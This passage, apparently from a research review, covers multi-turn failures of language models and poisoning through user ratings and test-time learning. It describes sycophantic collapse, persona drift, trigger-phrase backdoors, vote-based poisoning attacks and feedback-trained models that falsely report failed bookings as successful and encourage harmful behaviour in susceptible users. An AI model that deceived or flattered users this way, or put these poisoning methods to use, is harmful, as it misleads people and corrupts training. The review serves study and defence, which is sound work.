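The effect has shrunk somewhat in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

A separate replication, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found no such improvement. It ran the four right-or-wrong tasks five times on each of three models, with the pieces in a logical order so that a confusing sequence could not explain the result. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% across the four tasks with whole instructions and 48.5% with split ones. (The paper prints 92.7% for the first average, which does not match its four task scores.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.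 These drops cannot be compared directly with The Decoder's figure, which comes from six tasks and uses the list of pieces as its baseline.

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between user and model. They argue that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, and the model takes the next message as approval. When they had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6%. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

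They also claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That argument applies to many real requests but not to this experiment, in which the context contains every piece by the last turn. Training can remove most of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion weights to answer a request spread over several turns as they would have answered it in a single message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

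### Repeated disagreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers often test for it by having the user object to a correct reply. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, the user objected once. Hong, Byun and colleagues extended the test to five turns in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, is a set of 500 scripted conversations, which they ran on 17 models.

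In 100 of the conversations, the model had to defend one side of a debate while the user repeated the same message of disagreement four times without giving a reason. GPT-4o judged each reply. The main score is roughly the number of replies, out of five, before the model first abandons its side. GPT-4o scored 4.67 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.85, so repetition alone had little effect on the larger models over five turns. The small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.83.

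In the other conversations, the user's first question assumed a false fact or a stereotype, and the user then defended it with anecdotes, supposed evidence and claims that many people agree. GPT-4o scored 2.92 on false facts and only 1.23 on stereotypes. A score so close to 1 suggests that the model often failed to object from the start, rather than objecting and then giving way under pressure.

Hong and colleagues conclude that training a base model to be an assistant makes it more sycophantic, but their results are mixed. In tests on stereotypes, the chat versions of Qwen and Llama gave way sooner than the base versions, while Gemma's chat version held out longer. In tests on false facts, all three Qwen chat models did better than their base versions.

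*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change position. A model that ignores good arguments would therefore score as well as one that resists only empty pressure.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the conversation run for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was confidently wrong, for example believing that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It read each reply and answered with a new one-sentence argument. Each model answered 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 that assumed a stereotype. Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, and counted a collapse only when a model stated the false belief or stereotype as generally true in its own voice. A person checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 88. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of four commercial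 models had collapsed.

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. The stereotype figures may understate the problem, because a reply that recommended treating people differently based on nationality did not count as a collapse unless it also stated the stereotype.

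These totals could only rise with more turns, because each conversation stopped at its first collapse. The share of surviving conversations that collapsed in each stretch is more informative. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, that share was 27% in turns 6 to 10, 15% in turns 11 to 15, 11% in turns 16 to 20 and 17% in turns 21 to 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 34% to 7%. These figures show no sign of pressure building up until most conversations suddenly collapse. But the questions on which a model yields easily drop out early, so a falling average could hide a rising risk on each remaining question.

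The results depended heavily on what the user wrote. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts when the user adapted to its replies and on 20% when the user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. By turn 25, the collapse rate was 92% when Sonnet 5 played the user and 75% when Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, about twice the rate for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose when to make these appeals, so their timing may explain part of the difference.

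Four of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read, and it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were pleasing the user rather than being persuaded. A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its reply, but the finding is consistent with the weights not having changed.

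### Drift from the assistant's character

Developers often give a chatbot a role or a rule at the start of the context and expect it to last. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots, each with its own instructions, talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers argue that this is partly due to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the text at the beginning as the conversation grows. Because the other chatbot was following its own instructions, the test does not fully separate the effect of length from the influence of the partner's messages.

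A model can also drift from the helpful character it acquired in training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures this drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered 240 questions in its ordinary character and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while the researchers recorded its internal values, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary replies to get a direction in the space of internal values, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

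When the researchers gave the models prompts designed to make them play a harmful character, 65% to 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a role. Pushing the models' internal values towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful replies significantly rarer, so the axis can be used to change replies as well as describe them.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. None of the simulated users was trying to provoke misbehaviour. All three models tested stayed close to their usual character while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional troubles or questioned the model about its own nature. This pattern held whichever of three other models played the user. The conversations had the same maximum length, so length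 alone cannot explain the difference.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This fits poorly with the idea that each turn adds a little lasting pressure. But the messages depended on what had come before, so the conversation may have shaped the replies indirectly.

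Some drift was reversible within a single chat. In one example, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, its internal values returned to their normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half the runs.

A model that moves far from its usual character does not necessarily give harmful replies. Lu and colleagues put Qwen into many roles for one turn and then asked it harmful questions. The correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies as the demon.

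The researchers then limited how far a model could move, a technique they call activation capping. Write h for the internal values at one layer, v for the direction of the axis, scaled to length one, and τ for the lowest position allowed. The software replaces h by

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 4 and the current position h·v is 1, the limit adds 3v and raises the position to 4. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. The best settings applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings cut harmful replies to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

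That figure may be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from settings chosen because they did well on the same kind of test. It also comes mainly from single requests. For long conversations, the evidence is case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with the limit in place. Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about a conscious AI, but responded more cautiously with the limit. Llama had endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the limit it recognised the user's distress. The three models are also much less capable than frontier models, and none was using extended reasoning.

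### Bad examples that spread to other subjects

In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour in the context can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called in-context emergent misalignment. They explained it as a conflict between the model's safety and its tendency to follow the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how much of the effect depends on the harmful text itself and how much on how it is presented.

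Researchers placed eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in a model's context, then asked it 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. The same advice appeared either as answers an assistant had given or as extracts from documents. Across ten sets of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers. With the document extracts, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference persisted after the researchers removed every question close to finance, physical danger, medicine or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen the advice as an assistant's answers recommended cutting off the person's social support.

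The content also mattered. In a further test, the context presented the harmful advice as behaviour to continue, and Gemini gave misaligned replies to 54% of the unrelated questions. It gave none when the context presented safe advice of almost exactly the same length in the same way. The high rate required both the harmful text and the invitation to continue it. Without the invitation, past bad replies in a realistic chat history produced misaligned replies at most 4.8% of the time.

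Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. For financial advice, the effect on Gemini was strongest with two to eight bad examples and weakened in longer contexts, where Gemini refused more often. A developer's instruction to treat the added text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four comparisons, each with 105 replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around that instruction.

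The Bayesian account in the previous section cannot fully explain these results by itself. It predicts that bad replies in the context make further bad replies more likely, but the size of the effect evidently depends on how each model was trained to treat different parts of the context. A hostile user who fills a chat with bad text may therefore fail to corrupt the model.

### Separating length, topic and hostility

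If a model behaves worse in a long hostile conversation than in a short friendly one, the cause might be the number of turns, the subject or the user's hostility. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and keeps the others the same, which some of the comparisons above come close to doing.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues: pieces in one message or several | The task and its information | Number of turns | GPT-4o's score falls from 90.9 to 59.1 |
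| Lu and colleagues: coding or emotional support | Maximum length, no hostile intent | Topic | Much more drift in emotional support |
| Tang and colleagues: fixed or adaptive objections | Questions and five-turn limit | How the user objects | DeepSeek's collapse rate rises from 20% to 50% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues: safe or reckless advice | Length and presentation | Content of the context | Gemini's misaligned replies rise from 0% to 54% |

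None of the comparisons is perfect. Spreading a task over turns also changes when the model first tries to answer. Tone changes along with topic, because users who seek emotional support write differently from programmers. The persistent user in *SPINE* is mistaken rather than malicious, so that experiment measures the effect of pressure regardless of motive. A model receives only the user's words, so the same messages put the same text into the context whatever the user's reasons for typing them.

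Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied automated testing that includes deliberate attacks. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, they found that automated testers that learn from a model's replies still uncover many failures in newer models that pass almost all of an older, fixed multi-turn test.

A better experiment would combine the factors. Researchers could run conversations of 5, 15 and 50 turns, on coding and on emotional troubles, with friendly and hostile users, and end each with the same test question. The short and long conversations would need to contain similar messages, so that length did not simply mean more hostile content. Running a thousand conversations for each of the 12 combinations, enough to detect the difference between 5% and 8% in the introduction's worked example, would take 12,000 conversations. Laban and colleagues estimate that their simulations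 cost about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per conversation, so 12,000 would cost $300 at that price. Longer conversations with newer models would cost more, but a university laboratory could still easily afford the experiment.

### What simulated users leave open

Simulated users make it practical to run conversations in such numbers and to repeat the same conversation under different conditions. They also behave as instructed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of split tasks in systems that look up documents, tells its simulated user to be passive. The instructions describe the user as "inherently lazy" and allow at most one new piece of information per message. A real person who saw the model make a wrong assumption might correct it at once.

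Researchers disagree about the direction of the resulting error. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the problem, because real users misunderstand terms, lose patience and sometimes never supply all the information. Liu and colleagues think much of the loss comes from users who don't correct the model. Both could be right about different people, and only a study with human users could measure the loss in ordinary use. Laban's tasks were also all in English, and most had checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about creative writing or personal advice.

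The mistaken user in *SPINE* is unusual in the opposite way. It never gives up, never accepts a correction and finds a new argument every time. Few people would do that for 25 turns. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people argue with GPT-5.6 Terra about a false belief, and that 90 of them stop at turn 5 while the other 10 continue to turn 25. At the measured rates, about 29 of the 100 would see the model collapse, compared with 65 if everybody continued to turn 25. *SPINE* measures the collapse rates at turns 5 and 25, but not how many people would continue that long.

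Lu and colleagues had people check the simulated conversations for naturalness. They also used three different models to simulate users, which makes it less likely that the peculiarities of one model caused the drift. They still recommend repeating the study with human participants. Simulated conversations can measure what a model writes but not how much its replies would harm a real person, because a simulated user in distress cannot become more isolated, believe a false answer or act on bad advice.

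## Laboratory tests of training on users' feedback

A bad chat with a model whose weights are fixed during use can still affect other people if the developer later trains the model on the chat and the user's ratings. How much one user can change the model depends on how the training software turns a thumbs-up into a weight update and on the rest of the training data.

### From a rating to a weight update

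In the classic method of preference training, the reward model gives each reply a score r. If people compare replies w and l, the predicted probability that they prefer w is

σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, as in the introduction's worked example. If w leads by one point, about 73% of people should prefer it. Training the chatbot on these scores includes a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

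Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can leave out the reward model. Their method, known as DPO, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of replies and compares it with a frozen copy of its starting version. Write g(y) for the natural logarithm of the probability that the current model gives reply y, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Before training, g is zero for every reply. It becomes positive for replies that training has made more likely. If people preferred w to l, then

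DPO loss = −ln σ(β[g(w) − g(l)])

Training lowers this loss by making w more likely and l less likely. The constant β controls how far the model tends to move from the frozen copy. With β = 0.1, the loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 once w has become twice as likely and l half as likely. Each pair's weight in the update is proportional to σ(β[g(l) − g(w)]), which is one half at the start and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Every new pair therefore starts with the same weight, regardless of who supplied it.

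Users of a chatbot usually see one reply at a time and rate it good or bad, so their feedback doesn't come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Let f be 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Without its optional weights for good and bad examples, the formula is

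KTO loss = 1 − σ(fβ[g(y) − z])

Here z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. Training pushes g(y) above z after a thumbs-up and below z after a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, and could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good replies. They recommend it partly because single ratings, which anyone with an account can supply, are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

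### Why a reply must appear before a user can reward it

Users rate replies that the model has already written, so someone who wants to use ratings to teach a chatbot a false claim must first get it to write that claim. This can take a long time if the chatbot is very unlikely to write it.

Take the introduction's two replies again, where the model gives bad reply B with probability p and acceptable reply A otherwise. Suppose that B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing, so the average reward is p. Reinforcement learning moves the log-odds of B, x, in the direction that raises the average reward, and the expected push is the slope

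dp/dx = p(1 − p)

The push includes the factor p because the model must produce B before anyone can reward it, and the factor 1 − p because a reply that the model almost always gives has little room to become more likely. The push is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

With DPO, the factor p(1 − p) comes from the sampling of replies, not from the loss, which gives every fresh pair equal weight. If the model writes two replies independently, the chance of getting one A and one B is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 2% when p is 0.01. With KTO, B appears with probability p, and an upvote for it moves the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p at the start of training, so the product is again p(1 − p). The last column below gives the average number of requests a user would have to make to see B 200 times.

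| Chance of reply B | p(1 − p) | Requests needed for 200 upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 2,000,000 |

Downvoting the correct reply is a poor substitute for upvoting a particular wrong one. A real model has a huge number of possible replies, and making one less likely makes all the others slightly more likely, including "I don't know".

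Rounds of training can build on one another. Suppose each round adds 4p(1 − p) to the log-odds of B, where p is the current probability of B. A reply that starts at 5% reaches 50% after about seven rounds, but one that starts at 1% needs nearly 30. A hostile user can speed this up by writing a prompt that makes B likely in that one conversation. The prompt raises p immediately without changing the weights, and the user's upvote then adds the reply to the training data. This attack works only if what the model learns under the unusual prompt carries over to ordinary questions.

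### The invented animal

Attacks on preference data predate this idea, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used for preference training to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Another team attacked the reward model with corrupted feedback that same year. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison than the classic method. Attackers in such studies typically controlled both the prompts and the replies in the data, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do.

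In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote on responses, as an ordinary user can. One attack concerns the "wag", an animal that does not exist. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two statements, one saying that the wag is an animal of the African jungle and the other saying that there is no such species. When the model picks the first, the attacker upvotes the response.

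The researchers first checked whether models would comply with the request. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, both close to the 50% at which the expected push is greatest. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model in their main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with extra text around it.

They then simulated a service's feedback log with 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary ratings. After training Zephyr on this log with KTO, they asked it which of two statements about wags was correct, without the instruction to choose at random. It picked the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. When the attacker's prompts had also included the plain question "What is a wag?", the figure was 65%. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge was still about 60%, compared with 63.2% before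 training, so a developer who watched only such scores would have seen nothing unusual.

Hillel and colleagues also tried to plant false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing insecure code. The code connected to a financial website without checking that the site was genuine.

| Target | Kind of test | Poisoned examples | Poisoned answers after training |
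|---|---|---|---|
| Wag | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% (5% before) |
| Financial news | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Wag and financial news | Open-ended | 100 to 2,000, in sets of up to 5,000 | The model kept to its earlier knowledge |
| False facts, larger trial | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

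### What the attack failed to do

The open-ended results matter more for a public chatbot, since people seldom ask it to choose between two prepared statements. When asked simply what a wag was, the model repeated the claim only after the attacker supplied half of a much larger dataset, and then in only 16% of its answers. The 51% in the first row is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the simpler version of the attack took Zephyr from rejecting the claim to choosing it roughly half the time. Only the version with the plain question left Zephyr choosing the claim more often than not.

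Preference training can teach a model a false fact. In a separate experiment, Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data as upvoted replies to the plain question. The model then gave the false claim in 97% of two-option tests and 93% of open-ended ones. A user could not build that dataset by voting, because the model would almost never give the false answer to the plain question. The attack was limited mainly by how well training on the contrived prompt carried over to the plain question.

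Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already has than to make it assert something it would otherwise deny. The two-reply calculation is consistent with this, since a careless coding habit probably starts with a higher p than a belief in wags.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. The paper reports 11% for the poisoned choice in two-option tests and 5% for the poisoned content in open-ended answers, although it calls these effects comparable to those of KTO. It is unclear whether the 11% is the model's new rate or an increase over its old one. Either way, it is far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced from the same prompts.

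This does not make DPO safe in general. Sanderson and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in pairs whose prompts contained a trigger phrase. With 2% of the pairs swapped, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights trained with DPO complied with every harmful test request containing the phrase. Swapping even 5% had no meaningful effect with the classic method, which first trained a reward model on the pairs. The rejected replies in these pairs already contained the harmful help, so the attacker did not have to get the model to produce it.

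Hillel and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion weights each, probably far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot has. They did not test a live service, and a company may discard suspicious votes before training. Two hundred votes for an unknown animal, all on prompts that ask for a random choice, would look odd to anyone who examined the account. A filter that searched for one wording would offer less protection, because the attack worked about as well when the researchers varied the prompt.

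### Whether the number or the share matters

Hillel and colleagues dispute that honest ratings will drown out one person's malicious ratings on a large service, even though the honest ones are far more numerous. In their tests with financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. When they mixed the poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They argue that poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to cancel them.

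The strongest evidence for this view comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. When an attack succeeded, the model wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then wrote gibberish.

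The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack's success depended on the documents' share of the training text, it should have become weaker as the models grew.

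Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that comes later. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase was present, varying the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One formula that fits their results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. It implies that a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how little the requirement grows.

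These experiments all used trigger phrases, and none used ratings. A secret phrase does not occur in clean data, so clean examples never contradict what the model has learned about it. The number of examples needed also depends on the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20.

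Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite result for a different kind of target in *Phantom Transfer*. They had one model write short, ordinary answers under a hidden instruction to love a particular thing, such as Catholicism. They deleted every answer that mentioned that thing and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model still picked up the preference. In one comparison, doubling the number of poisoned answers from 2,000 to 4,000 had no added effect when the total also doubled, from 5,000 to 10,000.

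The two findings are compatible if clean data counteracts poisoned data only when it bears on the behaviour under attack. Ordinary ratings include nothing about wags, so they do not correct a false belief about wags. A general taste or manner shows in almost any reply, so almost any ordinary example can weaken it. If this explanation is right, one persistent user has a better chance of planting a claim about an obscure subject than of making a chatbot rude to everyone. Hillel and colleagues' open-ended trials of false facts cannot settle whether it is right, because the only trial that had any success had both the largest number and the largest share of poisoned examples.

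When an attack's success depends more on the number of malicious votes than on their share of all votes, collecting more honest ratings is a weak defence. Limiting how many votes count from each account should work better. If an attack needs 200 votes and the developer uses at most five from any account in each round of training, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit, and its value would depend on how easily people can open fake accounts.

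Later training on clean examples can also weaken or nearly remove a change. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In their language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the success rate to below 30%.

But a behaviour that no longer appears may still be easy to revive. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and found that clean preference training suppressed it almost completely, under both DPO and the classic method. The backdoor returned when they also poisoned a small part of the preference data. In the small Qwen model, an attacker who swapped up to 1% of the DPO pairs needed to poison only 0.5%, or about 22, of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse. Under the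 classic method, poisoning either stage alone had little effect on the finished model, but poisoning both succeeded. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both are safe.

### Harm that nobody intends

Users can also teach a model to behave badly by honestly giving good ratings to responses that please them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a service that repeatedly collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trains its model on them with KTO and releases the new version to the same kinds of users. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

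In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and over several rounds the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them. When trained on questions about politics, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

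Such behaviour took only a few rounds to develop, although it was almost absent at the start and the two-reply calculation might suggest that it would take many. A real model's replies vary by degrees, and a slightly more encouraging reply may get a slightly better rating. Training can then move the model from mild to strong encouragement without the model ever having to produce an extreme reply by chance. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that KTO responds to subtle differences between ordinary replies.

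At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, but the researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using the description of the user in its context. All the users shared the same weights, but the change in those weights was visible only to users who resembled the susceptible 2%.

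This selectivity makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original, probably because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Asking the model to explain its reasoning didn't help much either, because a model trained with 10% susceptible users almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues also point out that users could deliberately train a model through their votes to misbehave only with people who have a certain profile.

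The experiment's obvious weakness is that its users were language models told what to reward. The researchers argue that the same result would occur if only a small minority of real people rated this way. They saw similar harm when they repeated the training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights, so the effect is not limited to one small model.

Evidence from a deployed chatbot suggests that real users' ratings have related faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up. Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so rewarding predicted thumbs-ups encouraged sycophancy, the fault OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 became known for. Users also often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which favoured long answers over useful questions.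 The team stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

Limiting votes per account would do little to prevent this harm, because it comes from many people who each give a few sincere ratings.

### Filtering the data and preserving safe behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested whether a developer could filter out harmful conversations before training. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and rejected those in which the chatbot had behaved badly, even if the user had approved. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised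 most bad replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

Poisoned data is harder to filter when no single example looks suspicious. Draganov and colleagues told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how their attack worked and what it was meant to promote, and had it remove suspicious answers. Training on the remaining data still passed on the hidden liking, as did training on data in which another model had reworded every answer. Auditing the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong. This method would be difficult for an attacker who can only vote, because it depends on supplying the text of the replies.

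Another approach uses a small number of trustworthy ratings to correct for unreliable ones. According to *CleanRM* (2026), reward models tend to memorise errors in noisy feedback and pass them on to the chatbot. In its examples, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models complied with harmful requests framed as role-play, while those trained with the corrected reward model refused. The comparison uses selected examples, and the errors in the feedback were noise rather than votes chosen by an attacker, who might adapt to the correction.

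A developer can also try to protect the model's existing behaviour during training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 77% to 87% of harmful test requests. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems alone, with no harmful examples, also raised compliance, to 66%.

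The most reliable remedy they tested keeps a store of harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens when it refused them. During fine-tuning, the software minimises

loss on the new data + λ × ‖current scores − stored scores‖²

The second term grows when the model's response to a stored request moves away from the original refusal, and λ sets the term's weight. Training this way reduced compliance to between 2% and 6%. With only 50 stored requests, compliance was 3.5% in the mathematics task. The method also kept compliance below 5% when harmful examples made up 30% of the data. Accuracy on mathematics fell slightly, from 22.4% to 20.8%. The larger drawback was that the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

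Williams and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. They mixed examples from two safety datasets into each round of training, up to 75% of the total, but the model in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. Its scores on standard safety tests improved, which could have misled a developer. The two studies used different training methods. The stored examples also matched the danger much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, where both consisted of openly harmful requests. Encouraging a vulnerable user and believing in wags are different kinds of behaviour from complying with such requests. A developer can store refusals because it knows roughly which requests are dangerous, but it cannot store the right answer to every obscure question a hostile user might choose.

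## Laboratory tests of training during the conversation

A developer who trains on users' ratings can filter the data and test the new model before releasing it. Test-time learning removes that opportunity, because the service updates the model's weights between messages. A hostile message can then affect later replies through both the context and the weights. Researchers can separate these effects by sending the same messages to the same model with updating switched on and off. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (November 2026) reports the clearest measurement of this kind.

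### What happens at each turn

In the design described in the introduction, the model answers each message, and the service then trains the adapter on that message for one step. The service keeps the adapter until the session ends. The training step makes the model better at predicting the message's words, so it needs no ratings.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, designed the training step, which lowers the perplexity of the message. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

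perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The method weights each message in proportion to its perplexity, so a message with a perplexity of 40 counts twice as much as one with a perplexity of 20. It can also skip messages whose perplexity is below a threshold.

It may seem odd that learning to predict a question should improve the answer. Write x for the question, y for the answer and η for the step size. For a small training step on x,

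change in ln p(y | x) ≈ η ∇ln p(x) · ∇ln p(y | x)

The right-hand side is positive when weight changes that make the question more likely also make the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 batches of questions and answers from specialised fields, and the product was zero or positive in 98.75% of them.

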